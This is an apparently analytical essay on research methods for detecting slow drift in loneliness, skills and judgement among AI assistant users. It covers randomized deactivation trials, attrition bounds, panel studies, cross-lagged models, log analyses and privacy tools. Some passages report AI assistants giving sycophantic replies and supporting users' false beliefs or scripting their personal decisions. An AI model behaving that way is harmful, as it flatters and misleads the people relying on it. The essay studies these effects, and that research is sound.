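| 0.10 SD | Loneliness during the AI break | 1,570 | 1,180 | 800 |
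| 0.30 SD | The effect Zhao and colleagues planned for | 175 | 131 | 89 |
| 0.50 SD | About a year of drift, if none wears off | 63 | 47 | 32 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many participants. At the rates Zhao and colleagues paid, a study with 20,000 people in each group would cost about $2.6 million in participant payments alone.

How much starting scores help depends on the outcome being measured. Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, collected 464 correlations between starting and follow-up scores from 20 health trials. The average was 0.50, and the correlation declined as the surveys got further apart. A year-long study of drift will therefore gain less from starting scores than a two-week one.

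The minimum detectable effect of a finished study is 2.8 times its standard error. Zhao and colleagues chose their sample to detect an effect of at least 0.30 SD, allowing for 20% dropout. With the 500 people who completed the two weeks, a simple comparison of final scores could reliably detect only effects of 0.25 SD or more. But the reported p-value of 0.028 implies a standard error of about 0.045 SD, which makes the minimum detectable effect 0.13 SD.

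Most of that improvement came from asking people about loneliness before the break and four times during it. If any two of a person's scores correlate at 0.7, adjusting for one starting score reduces the required sample to 0.51 times its original size, and also averaging four later scores reduces it to about 0.29 times. This increases power without adding participants, but the average understates effects that build up over time. If an effect grows steadily from zero, the average of four evenly spaced surveys is only about five-eighths of the final effect. For slow changes, it would be better to put the repeated surveys close together at the end.

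### Why significant results from small studies exaggerate

Suppose the true effect of the break was 0.05 SD. With a standard error of 0.045, an estimate has to reach 0.088 SD to be significant. The study would have only a 20% chance of a significant result, and every significant estimate in the right direction would be at least 1.8 times the true effect. Those estimates would average 0.11 SD, which is more than double the true effect and close to what Zhao and colleagues reported. If the true effect was 0.10 SD, significant estimates would average 0.13 SD.

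*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) calls this factor the exaggeration ratio. It is 1.12 in a study with 80% power, but becomes a problem when power falls below 50%. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (van Zwet, Schwab and Senn, 2020) analysed 23,747 medical trials and found a median power of 13%. It estimates that a result which only just reaches significance typically overstates the true effect by a factor of 1.7. Dividing the 0.10 SD effect of the AI break by 1.7 would give about 0.06 SD, though medical treatments may be a poor guide to giving up ChatGPT.

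These calculations need a guess about the true effect, so they can't correct an estimate by themselves. Lakens (2025) quotes Gelman as saying they mainly have "rhetorical value" and notes that he would not use them in practice. They are still a good reason not to take a barely significant estimate at face value.

The estimated effect rose from 0.10 SD during the break to 0.16 SD at follow-up, but the true effect could easily have stayed the same or shrunk. The p-values imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 0.01 to 0.19 SD during the break and 0.03 to 0.30 SD at follow-up, which overlap heavily.

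An exaggerated estimate can also make the next study too small, as *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes for drug trials. With r = 0.7, a team that believed the estimate of 0.16 SD would recruit about 310 people per group. If the true effect is 0.05 SD, the team would need about 3,200 per group. The smaller study would have about a 14% chance of a significant result, and a nonsignificant one would look like evidence that the original finding was false.

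### A change from the registered plan

Exaggeration gets worse when researchers can choose between several analyses after seeing the data, because they may pick one that gives a significant result. Preregistration guards against this by requiring researchers to publish their plan beforehand. Zhao and colleagues had planned to compare scores at the end of the two weeks, adjusted for starting scores. They disclose that their main analysis uses all the surveys together instead. As a check, they ran the planned type of model, with weights to account for dropout, and report that the estimates were similar in size and direction.

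The check is reassuring about the size of the effect, but the planned analysis is less precise than the new model. If starting and final scores correlate at 0.7, the planned analysis would have a standard error of about 0.064 SD. An estimate would then have to reach 0.125 SD to be significant, so an effect of 0.10 SD would have fallen short. Switching to the new model is defensible because it makes better use of the data, but the finding's statistical significance probably depends on the switch.

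### Who answered the follow-up

Two weeks after the break, 233 of the 306 people in the two-week group answered the follow-up survey (76%), compared with 209 of the 319 in the one-day group (66%). Dropout was lower in the two-week group, although it is usually higher in the group with the harder task. This may be because people in the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus, and those in the one-day group only $5.71.

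Randomization can't guarantee that the people who answered the survey in each group are alike. Suppose people who felt low tended to ignore the survey, and the larger bonus gave the two-week group more goodwill toward the researchers. The difference in loneliness could then partly reflect who replied.

Zhao and colleagues handled missing answers with a method that assumes data are "missing at random", meaning that those who left are no different from those who stayed once the model accounts for what people said earlier. The assumption fails if someone stops answering because of something that happened since the last survey, such as a break-up.

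### Trimming the larger group

The economist David Lee developed a way to find out how much damage uneven dropout could do. Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, was studying a job training programme, where wages were missing for everyone without a job. The method works as follows:

1. Find the excess share of respondents in the group that answered more. Here it is (76.1 − 65.5) / 76.1, or about 14% of the two-week group's respondents, which is about 33 people.
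2. Assume that these extra people were the least lonely of all, remove the least lonely 14% from the two-week group, and recalculate the effect.
3. Do the same with the loneliest 14%.

The two results are called Lee bounds, and the true effect lies between them, apart from sampling error. We can estimate roughly how far apart they are without the individual answers. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, removing 14% from one end moves the average of the rest by about 0.26 SD. The table applies this rough calculation, which is not from the paper, to the follow-up and the end of the break.

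| | End of the break | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week group who answered | 263 of 306 (86%) | 233 of 306 (76%) |
| One-day group who answered | 237 of 319 (74%) | 209 of 319 (66%) |
| Share to trim | 14% | 14% |
| Largest possible shift in the average | 0.25 SD | 0.26 SD |
| The same, adjusting for starting scores (r = 0.7) | 0.18 SD | 0.18 SD |
| Reported effect on loneliness | 0.10 SD | 0.16 SD |

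In both columns, dropout alone could in principle explain the whole effect. At follow-up, the adjusted bounds run from a drop in loneliness of about 0.35 SD to an increase of 0.02 SD. The bounds for the reported effect during the break may be narrower than the table shows, because that estimate also uses earlier surveys.

But the worst case is very unlikely, since it requires all 33 extra people to be the least lonely in the group. To produce the follow-up result by themselves, they would have to be about 1.2 SD less lonely at follow-up than other respondents who had started with the same score. For the effect during the break, the figure is about 0.7 SD. Dropout therefore probably doesn't explain all of the follow-up result, but it could easily account for a third of it.

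The bounds also depend on an assumption Lee calls monotonicity, which here means that everyone who would have answered after a one-day break would also have answered after a two-week one. If the long break annoyed some people into leaving while the bonus persuaded others to stay, the true range is wider, and we can't tell from the data whether this happened. The bounds also don't apply to people who would have answered under only one of the two assignments.

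Lee's results show that a difference in dropout between groups harms an estimate far more than a high overall dropout rate. About 90 weeks into the job training study, wages were missing for 54% of people, but at almost equal rates in the two groups, so the bounds on the programme's effect were close together, at 4.2% and 4.3%. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes two experiments in which more people quit the AI conversation than the control tasks. The share to trim was 8% to 10% in one and 0.7% to 2.4% in the other.

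Even the lowest of those figures is a problem for studies of slow drift, because trimming 0.7% can move an average by about 0.02 SD, as much as two weeks of drift in the imaginary case. Recruiting more people narrows the confidence interval but not the bounds, so a team looking for very small effects may do better to spend its money on keeping response rates equal. Detailed baseline data also help. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) explains how trimming separately among people with similar starting characteristics tightens the bounds.

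### People who were never in the study

Besides losing participants to attrition, a study can exclude people before it begins. Zhao and colleagues wanted active ChatGPT users who would accept $40 a week to stop using it. They screened 7,900 people, found 2,895 who were willing, and invited 1,250 who met all their criteria. This excluded anyone who had already given up ChatGPT and anyone who needed it too much to stop for that amount.

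Studying only current users causes survivorship bias when a system's effect on people influences whether they keep using it. If an assistant makes 200 of its 1,000 initial users lonelier by 0.30 SD and the other 800 lonelier by 0.05 SD, the average effect is 0.10 SD. If 150 of the 200 more affected people notice and quit, the average among the remaining 850 is about 0.065 SD. Even a perfect deactivation experiment on current users would miss about a third of the effect on everyone who had tried the assistant. The experiment could instead overstate the effect if most people who quit had found the assistant useless and never made it part of their routines.

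People who refuse to stop using AI may matter even more, and they are becoming harder to recruit. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, ran an experiment with software developers in which AI was randomly allowed or banned for each task. It paid $50 an hour, down from $150 in an earlier study. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. METR concluded that its data didn't reliably measure how much AI speeds up developers.

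The comparison between the two-week and one-day groups is still fair, since both contain the same kind of people, but the result describes only people who would accept $40 a week to go without AI assistants. Someone who would refuse may have replaced far more of their human contact with AI than the participants had, or may just have a job that requires AI.

### Finding the people who leave

The most direct remedy for attrition is to contact the people who stopped answering again. In the one-day group, 110 people skipped the follow-up. If the researchers had picked 40 of them at random and persuaded all 40 to answer, by telephone or for a larger payment, each could have represented nearly three of the 110. People who break the rules should also stay in the study and keep getting surveys. Paying both groups the same generous amount for the last survey, separately from any bonus for abstaining,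 would give them more equal reasons to answer it.

Longer studies can add a refreshment sample, a new group recruited partway through from the original population. If participants who have stayed for a year are less lonely than comparable newcomers, either lonely people have been leaving or a year of surveys has changed those who stayed. Newcomers have no scores from the start of the study, so they are better for checking a long-running panel than for replacing it.

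To include people who quit before the study, researchers would have to recruit from a list of everyone who opened an account in a certain month, whether or not they still use it. AI companies have such lists, but outside researchers usually don't. Outside researchers could instead find former users through a large survey of the general population, but they would have to rely on people's memory of when and why they stopped.

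To recruit people who are reluctant to give up AI, METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, but a shorter break leaves less time for old habits to return. Researchers could also randomly vary how much they offer each person to stop using AI. If those who agree only at $200 a week respond more strongly to stopping than those who agree at $40, the effect is probably larger still among people who refuse every offer.

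## Following the same users for months: surveys linked to usage records

Most people would have to be paid to give up AI assistants for a year, which few researchers could afford. In a panel study, participants instead use whatever they like, and researchers survey them every few months. If the researchers also have usage records, they can check whether the people whose use changed are the ones whose answers changed.

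### Six months with Claude users

For *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), Anthropic surveyed 2,192 users of Claude, its AI assistant, in March 2026 and 624 of them again in September, and compared their answers with records of their Claude use. Participants rated their life satisfaction, capability (how confident they were in their skills), self-knowledge and relationships.

Average capability fell from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5, according to *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a detailed account on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网). The other three measures did not change significantly. The question about whether people were building new skills and knowledge had the largest fall, 0.12 points. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, capability fell by 0.27 points, three times the overall drop.

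Participants' habits of using AI may also have shifted slightly. In March, 38% said they sometimes used AI out of habit rather than need. By September, participants agreed significantly less that they controlled how much they used AI and that using it was a considered choice. However, a broader score for deliberate use had not changed significantly.

Both capability averages come from the same 624 people, so the fall can't be due to a change in who answered. But they are only 28% of the original group. If the other 1,568 had gained just 0.04 points on average, capability across the whole group would not have fallen.

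The fall also can't be attributed to AI, because Anthropic had no comparison group of people who don't use Claude. Many young people start a course or a job in September, and beginners often feel less capable than they did a few months earlier. News about AI outperforming skilled professionals could lower confidence even among people who never use it. Claude also changed between the surveys. In the spring, 8% of women's conversations and 2.6% of men's contained clearly sycophantic replies, but by September only 1% and 0.5% did.

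Anthropic was studying its own product with questions it had written. *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers, who thought it would have been fairly easy to use validated measures instead. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, pointed out the conflict of interest, although the results agreed with what he had seen. Anthropic did publish an unflattering result, which is somewhat reassuring, but a company that owns both the product and the records still decides which questions get asked. Anthropic acknowledges on a page about independent research that analyses published by AI labs "often answer the lab's questions" rather than those of outside researchers.

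### Why use did not predict the change

Anthropic found no evidence that changes in how much people used Claude explained the fall in capability. Another Chinese site, Ifeng (凤凰网), reports in *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026) that people whose use grew even rated their capability slightly higher, and concludes that AI should not be blamed.

That conclusion doesn't follow. If using an assistant lowered everyone's confidence by 0.09 points, whether they used it for ten minutes a day or two hours, AI would have caused the entire fall even though change in use was unrelated to change in capability. Anthropic also raises the possibility that use helps some people and harms others, and those effects could cancel out. Claude's records also don't include time spent with ChatGPT or Gemini.

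Noise in the questionnaire makes the result weaker still. According to Ifeng, the scales had internal consistency of 0.60 to 0.69, where 1 would mean that the questions in a scale agree perfectly. Take 0.65 as the share of the variation in scores that is real, and assume that people's true scores in March and September correlate at 0.9. The share of the variation in individual changes that is real is then:

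(0.65 − 0.9 × 0.65) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.65) = 0.065 / 0.415 = 0.16

Most of the apparent differences in how people changed would be noise. A true correlation of 0.20 between change in use and change in capability would appear as about 0.08, even with perfect usage records. With 624 people, the minimum detectable correlation is 0.11, so Anthropic could easily have missed the relationship.

The average change is much more reliable because random errors mostly cancel across hundreds of people. On the same assumptions, the panel could reliably detect an average change of 0.10 SD, and drift of 0.01 SD a week would reach 0.26 SD in six months. The panel was therefore large enough to detect slow change in the group, but it couldn't separate change caused by the AI system from change that would have happened anyway.

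In the March data, how much people used Claude's website and apps was almost unrelated to any of the four measures. How deliberately they used AI correlated with all four, from 0.17 for life satisfaction to 0.36 for self-knowledge. Part of this difference may arise because the amount of use came from logs, while people rated both their deliberateness and their wellbeing in the same questionnaire. Someone who tends to give high ratings will score high on both. When Anthropic adjusted for this tendency, the links with self-knowledge and relationships remained fairly clear, but those with capability and life satisfaction weakened.

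### Feeling capable with an assistant at hand

Self-rated capability may also be a poor guide to skill. In interviews about their abilities, 535 participants made 1,221 statements about particular skills. About 80% said they had gained or improved at least one skill, and 15% said at least one had deteriorated. Reports of deterioration were more common among 18- to 24-year-olds (25%) than among people aged 45 and over (7%). Yet people who reported a deteriorating skill did not rate their overall capability significantly lower than others did.

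Anthropic suggests that people may have begun to count what AI can do as part of their own ability. A programmer who can no longer write a function by hand can still deliver the software, and may see no reason to rate their own ability lower. In that case the meaning of "capable" has changed, as in response shift, and the score could stay level while unaided skill declines. About 69% of the descriptions of newly gained skills involved relying on AI, compared with 39% for improvements in skills people already had.

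Anthropic didn't test anyone's skills. Having people do a short task without AI at each survey, such as finding the error in a piece of code, would have shown whether they had lost an ability or only confidence in it.

### Does use come before loneliness?

Repeated surveys let researchers use the order of events as a clue to what causes what. Folk and Dunn (2026) took this approach to people's use of chatbots for company in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* They surveyed adults in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia four times over a year, with 2,149 participants according to PsyPost.

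The usual tool for such data is the cross-lagged panel model. Write U(t) for a person's chatbot use at survey t and L(t) for their loneliness. The model has two equations:

L(t+1) = a₁ + b₁·L(t) + c₁·U(t) + error

U(t+1) = a₂ + b₂·U(t) + c₂·L(t) + error

The coefficients b₁ and b₂ measure how far loneliness and chatbot use persist from one survey to the next. Among people who are equally lonely now, c₁ measures whether the heavier users are lonelier at the next survey. Among people who use chatbots equally now, c₂ measures whether the lonelier ones use them more later.

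Both coefficients can be positive even when neither use nor loneliness affects the other. Suppose two people both score 50 for loneliness today, but only one of them talks to a chatbot every day. If lonely people generally use chatbots more, the daily user is more likely to be someone who usually scores 60 and is having a good week. By the next survey that person will probably be back near 60, and the rise will appear in the model as an effect of chatbot use.

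The table shows how large this error can be if each person has a fixed usual level of loneliness and of use, the two levels correlate at 0.4, and all other variation is random. In each row, people's use at one survey correlates at 0.7 with their use at the next.

| Correlation between a person's loneliness scores at successive surveys | Apparent effect of use on later loneliness | Apparent effect of loneliness on later use |
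|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (noisy measure) | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.85 (stable measure) | 0.05 | 0.10 |

With 2,000 people, all six coefficients would be statistically significant. An incautious researcher would report a vicious circle between chatbots and loneliness.

Folk and Dunn's results resemble the top and bottom rows of the table. With a single question about emotional isolation, increased chatbot use predicted increased loneliness. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted later increases in use, but use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Chatbots may affect a passing feeling of isolation without changing the underlying connection. However, the table shows that a difference in noise between the two measures can also shift the results of an ordinary cross-lagged model in this way.

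### Comparing people with their own average

Within-person models remove stable differences by splitting each score into three parts. For person i at survey t:

L(i,t) = M(t) + K(i) + l(i,t)

M(t) is the average of everyone at that survey, which includes the effects of season and news. K(i) is how far this person usually is from the average. The remainder, l(i,t), is how much lonelier than usual the person is at that survey. The model splits use in the same way, with u(i,t) as the remainder, and applies the cross-lagged equations to the remainders alone:

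l(i,t+1) = b₁·l(i,t) + c₁·u(i,t) + error

u(i,t+1) = b₂·u(i,t) + c₂·l(i,t) + error

Now c₁ measures whether someone who uses a chatbot more than is usual for them is lonelier than usual at the next survey. In the invented data behind the table, both cross-lagged effects would be zero. The model needs at least three surveys, so four are enough. Folk and Dunn describe increases in use and loneliness rather than high levels, which is closer to the within-person question.

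Events that affect one person at one time can still bias the model's estimates. Someone whose partner leaves in April may turn to a chatbot that month and be lonelier than usual in July, and the loneliness would wrongly appear as an effect of the chatbot. The interval between surveys matters too. If an evening of chatting affects loneliness for two days, surveys months apart will miss it.

Within-person models have a more awkward limitation for studying drift, because they estimate effects from changes in each person's use. Someone who talks to a companion app for an hour every evening all year has no such changes. If that steady use makes them a little lonelier each month, c₁ can't capture it. Any effect from before the first survey becomes part of K(i), the person's supposedly natural level, which the model removes along with all other stable differences between people. Any effect that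 all users share becomes part of M(t).

Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. They suspect that easy but shallow conversations with chatbots crowd out more rewarding ones with people. Two shorter studies are consistent with that idea. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, had participants spend two weeks texting a supportive chatbot, texting a randomly chosen first-year student, or writing a brief journal entry. Texting the chatbot did not bring the same psychological benefits as texting the student. In the other study, participants whom Zhao and colleagues paid to stop using AI assistants saw more people in person. Together with the panel, these studies make it more plausible that chatbot use leads to loneliness, although most of the people who stopped had been using AI for tasks rather than company.

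### Recording what people do

Anthropic can look up what its users do with Claude, and OpenAI has combined an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions with surveys of selected users. Independent researchers have to ask participants for their usage records or install a tool that creates them. Each method leaves out some of a person's AI use.

| Method | What it records | What it misses |
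|---|---|---|
| Browser extension | Sites visited in one browser and, if designed for it, the text on the page | Phone apps, other browsers and computers without the extension |
| Phone meter | Which app is open and for how long | Usually, what the person reads or writes in the app |
| Screenshots at intervals | Whatever is on the screen, including inside apps | Anything between two captures, and other devices |
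| Donated chat history | The text and dates of past conversations, including those from before the study | Deleted chats, other accounts and other assistants |

Untracked devices can make a habit appear to change when it hasn't. In March, a participant might use an assistant for 20 minutes a day on a laptop and 10 on a phone, then in September for 10 minutes on the laptop and 20 on the phone. A browser extension on the laptop would show use falling by half, and a phone meter would show it doubling, although total use stayed at 30 minutes a day. Researchers can catch some of these cases by asking in every survey which devices and assistants people use.

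Many people also refuse to share records. In the AI deactivation experiment, 326 of 625 participants (52%) shared their ChatGPT records. In the 2023 study of X's algorithm, 46% of those who started on the chronological feed gave their account names. The number who recorded their feeds at the end equaled about 12% of the number who completed the final survey. People who confide in a chatbot have more reason to refuse than people who use it for spreadsheets, so the missing records may belong to the people whose feelings are most likely to have changed.

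People who know that researchers are watching may avoid embarrassing subjects at first and then relax. Personal conversations would then seem to increase over the first few weeks, and researchers could easily mistake this for growing attachment. Discarding the first weeks of tracking would help. Donated histories avoid the problem for conversations from before the person heard about the study.

Chat histories can also show whether someone is confiding in a character or playing a game, while a phone meter records only the minutes. Yutong Zhang, Dora Zhao and colleagues compared how people used Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, with their survey answers about wellbeing. *People With AI Friends Feel Worse* reports that frequent users tended to report lower wellbeing. PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026)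 says that the researchers analysed conversations from more than 1,000 users and that people with small social networks who sought virtual friends had poor wellbeing. These results are correlations, and unhappy people may be more likely to confide in a chatbot.

Even a company with complete logs may analyse only a small part of them. For another survey, described in its June *Economic Index* report, Anthropic (2026) linked the answers of about 9,700 Claude users to a random sample of up to 20 sessions each from mid-May to early June. If someone delegates whole tasks to Claude in half of their sessions, the share in a sample of 20 will typically differ from the true share by about 11 percentage points. Two samples taken months apart could differ by 30 points through chance alone. Samples of this size are adequate for comparing large groups, but too small to show a change in one person's habits.

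Anthropic also excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions, which removed people who had nearly stopped using Claude. In a panel, that rule would create survivorship bias. Computer and mathematical workers made up about 30% of respondents, compared with 4% of US employment, so the survey's averages come from an unusual group of workers.

### When reports and logs disagree

Many panels have no usage records and instead ask people how much they use AI. These self-reports may be unreliable. In the deactivation experiment, participants reported using AI less after the longer break, but the ChatGPT records did not clearly show a drop. Some participants may have cut back on other assistants. People who have just been paid to stop using AI may also want to believe that they use it less.

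Random errors in people's estimates of their use make its correlation with loneliness look weaker than it is, but errors that depend on mood can create a correlation that doesn't exist. For example, suppose everyone uses a chatbot for 30 minutes a day, but people who feel low remember 40 minutes and the rest remember 25. The survey would link heavier use to low mood, and so would a within-person model, because each person's estimate would change with their mood.

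Logs aren't always more accurate than self-reports, since the app may be open while the user is doing something else. For studying drift, it is best to collect both from the same people. A sudden gap between reported and logged use may then mean that someone has changed device, switched to another assistant, or begun opening the app without noticing.

### Adding random assignment to a panel

Panels have followed people for six months or a year, while the randomized chatbot studies lasted from five days to eight weeks. Panel members also choose their own assistant and topics, and they aren't paid to have a set number of conversations. Panels are therefore better suited to finding out which changes happen in ordinary life, and at what age or after how long. But people choose how much to use AI for their own reasons, and neither usage records nor within-person equations can fully account for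 those reasons.

Researchers could add an experiment to an existing panel. They might give a randomly chosen half of its members a free subscription to an AI assistant, without requiring them to use it, and keep surveying everyone for a year.

The subscription probably wouldn't change how much most people use AI, which would make its average effect hard to detect. If it led only one in five people to use AI more, and raised their loneliness by 0.10 SD, the average difference between the groups would be 0.02 SD. Detecting that would take about 20,000 people in each group, even if starting and final scores correlated at 0.7. Few academic panels are that large, but an AI company could run such an experiment among its own users by randomly choosing who gets a feature and sending both groups the same survey.

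## Trends in conversation logs and public speech

AI companies hold records of far more conversations than any panel study could collect, and they can search them for signs of change without surveying users. But a trend across millions of conversations may not reflect changes in individual people. The same problem affects research on public speech, where words that ChatGPT uses unusually often seem to be spreading.

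### Rating 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed nearly 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer version of Anthropic's assistant. They looked for three patterns that could undermine users' own judgement:

- Reality distortion, where the assistant supports false or unfounded beliefs, such as a user's belief in a government plot.
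- Value judgement distortion, where the user hands moral judgements to the assistant, for instance by repeatedly asking whether they are a good person.
- Action distortion, where the user lets the assistant make personal decisions or write personal messages, and appears to follow its script word for word.

They rated each pattern from "none" to "severe". They also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: emotional attachment to the assistant, dependence on it, treating it as an authority, and being in a vulnerable state.

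These ratings measure the potential for harm. A log can show that Claude drafted a break-up message, but seldom whether the user sent it or whether it expressed what the user wanted. Some users later told Claude that they regretted sending a message or had acted on a false belief. Claude found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%. Both figures are probably too low, since many people would never report back. The definitions also exclude some kinds of drift, because Sharma and colleagues don't count a changed habit or a lost skill as harmful in itself.

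A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as coding help. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,233, about 7% of the total. Anthropic estimates that the potential was severe in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and less than 1% of those on software.

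To check the ratings, a person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus gave exactly the same rating in 74% of the 350 cases and was within one level in 96%. That is decent agreement on such subjective questions, but it is weak evidence that very low rates are accurate. Opus rated about 1,140 conversations as severe reality distortion, or 1% of those it rated. False alarms alone could produce that whole figure if Opus wrongly gave a severe rating to 1% of conversations, and a check on 50 conversations can't rule out an error rate that low. The rates could also be too low, because in a separate test the screening step discarded about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

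Claude.ai users can rate responses with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average for all three patterns. Ratings were below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's words and regretted it, but this is partly circular because expressions of regret were one of the signs Opus used to identify these cases. People who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. A per-episode metric would therefore count some of the most worrying conversations as successes.

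### A rise that may not be in the users

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in conversations that users had rated, which it keeps for longer. They used 563,612 of these, from October 2024 to November 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, especially after May 2025, but stayed below 10%.

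The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which may have answered the same requests differently. But it took several months, so a new model can't be the whole explanation. People also began to rate more conversations on personal subjects such as relationships and mental health, where the risk is highest. That can't fully explain the rise either, because the rates also went up within those subjects. But the users discussing each subject may have changed, or become more willing to talk about their troubles.

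Changes in which conversations people rate could also produce a rise. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 50 show one of the three patterns and 200 are complaints about faulty code. If a better model then reduces the complaints to 50, the share of rated conversations showing a pattern rises from 5.0% to 5.9%, although their number is the same. The overall share of thumbs up did rise, from 76% to 84%, as one would expect if complaints became rarer.

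New users can have a much larger effect. In the invented figures below, everyone has the same number of conversations, and nobody changes.

| | Users in January | Users in December | Share of each person's conversations showing a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly work | 900 | 900 | 1% |
| Mostly personal | 100 | 400 | 10% |
| **Average in January** | | | **1.9%** |
| **Average in December** | | | **3.8%** |

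The average doubles because 300 people with personal troubles have joined. Even if every person's rate had fallen by a fifth during the year, to 0.8% and 8%, the average would still have risen to 3.0%. Separating work users from personal users would solve the problem here, but a company can correct only for differences it has recorded, so following the same people over time is safer. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation in isolation, so their data can't show whether anyone changed.

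### Following heavy users of ChatGPT

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) includes a log analysis that followed individual users of Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. OpenAI conducted the analysis alongside its randomized trial with the MIT Media Lab. It added anyone who ranked among the mode's 1,000 heaviest users on any given day and followed them until the study ended. The main analysis covers three months of use by about 6,000 of these people, who mostly spoke English.

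A language model labelled each conversation for 25 signs of emotional use, such as a user seeking support or ChatGPT calling the user by a pet name. Most people rarely or never showed most of these signs, but a few showed some of them in more than half of their conversations, so hardly anyone was close to the average.

For each person with at least 14 days of use, the researchers calculated the share of conversations showing a given sign on each day and fitted a straight line:

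share on day t = a + b·t

A positive slope b means that the sign became more common in that person's conversations. Most slopes were close to zero or negative, but a small group of people had clearly positive ones. Because each line covers only one person, new users joining ChatGPT can't produce a positive slope, which avoids the problem in the table.

People joined the study on an unusually busy day, so regression to the mean could explain some of the falling slopes. Requiring 14 days of use removed about half of the group, including anyone who soon gave up voice mode. Chance could also explain some of the small group with rising slopes. If someone has five conversations a day, each with a steady 20% chance of showing a sign, their fitted line over 14 days of use would typically rise or fall by about 15 percentage points through luck alone. Shuffling the order of each person's days and refitting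 the lines would show how many steep slopes to expect by chance.

Even when a slope reflects real change, researchers can't determine its cause from the logs alone. Phang and colleagues say they knew too little about users to separate the model's effects from those of events in users' lives. Some labels also describe ChatGPT's words rather than the user's, so a model update could change those labels even if the user hadn't changed.

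Following people over time requires linking their conversations, which makes those people easier to identify. Phang and colleagues attached the labels to internal user identifiers and kept the labels but not the text. But even a record of the days on which someone used an assistant can be enough to identify them. If people use it on a random half of all days, there are about a million possible patterns of use over 20 days. Anyone who knew a person's pattern could pick that person out of 100,000 users about nine times in ten, and could then see from the labels when that person began to sound lonely.

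### How Clio hides individuals

Sharma and colleagues wanted to describe the conversations they had found without reading them, so they used Clio, a system that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, had built at Anthropic. It works in five steps:

1. A language model extracts features from each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out names and other private details.
2. The system turns each topic description into a list of numbers, so that similar topics get similar numbers, and groups neighbouring conversations into clusters.
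3. It drops clusters that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A language model writes a title and a summary for each remaining cluster, again without private details.
5. Another check by a language model removes any summary that still contains private information.

Analysts see only the clusters that remain. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right broad topic. An audit covering 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final clusters.

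These protections depend on language models following instructions, and no one has proved that the models always will. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) found that safeguards of this kind can leak private details. Anthropic has since reported that outside auditors could not identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues don't think the audit settles the matter.

Anthropic can also turn off some of the protections. When it uses Clio to look for misuse, it keeps the small clusters, and a few authorized employees can trace the results back to accounts. The company could therefore follow individuals, and only its own policy prevents this in ordinary research.

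Clio's privacy steps can hide drift that affects only a few people, because their conversations may never form a cluster large enough to keep. Clio also groups conversations rather than people, so an analyst may see that a cluster about loneliness has grown, but not whether the people in those conversations were discussing spreadsheets six months earlier.

### A formal guarantee and its price

Differential privacy replaces trust in these layers with a mathematical limit on what a published result can reveal. Let D and D′ be two sets of conversations that are identical except that one of them contains an extra conversation. A procedure M, which includes some randomness, is differentially private if, for every set of possible results E:

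Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

A small ε means strong privacy. At ε = 0.1, including your conversation makes any published result at most about 1.1 times as likely as it would be without it. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and at ε = 10 it is about 22,000, which limits almost nothing. The term δ is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit fails.

The simplest way to publish a count privately is to add random noise with a standard deviation of √2 × k / ε, where k is the most that one protected person or conversation could change the count. The table shows how much noise this adds to each monthly count of a given type of conversation.

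| What the guarantee protects | Noise at ε = 1 | Noise at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 1.4 | 14 |
| One person's month, with up to 20 conversations | 28 | 280 |
| One person's year, with 12 monthly counts | 340 | 3,400 |

The last row is much higher because the privacy losses from the 12 counts add up, leaving each count with only a twelfth of the total ε. Noise of 340 on each count would hide a rise from 1,000 to 1,100 worrying conversations a month over the year, but would hardly affect the measurement of a rise from 100,000 to 110,000. More refined methods need less noise, but changes in rare types of conversation remain the hardest to study privately.

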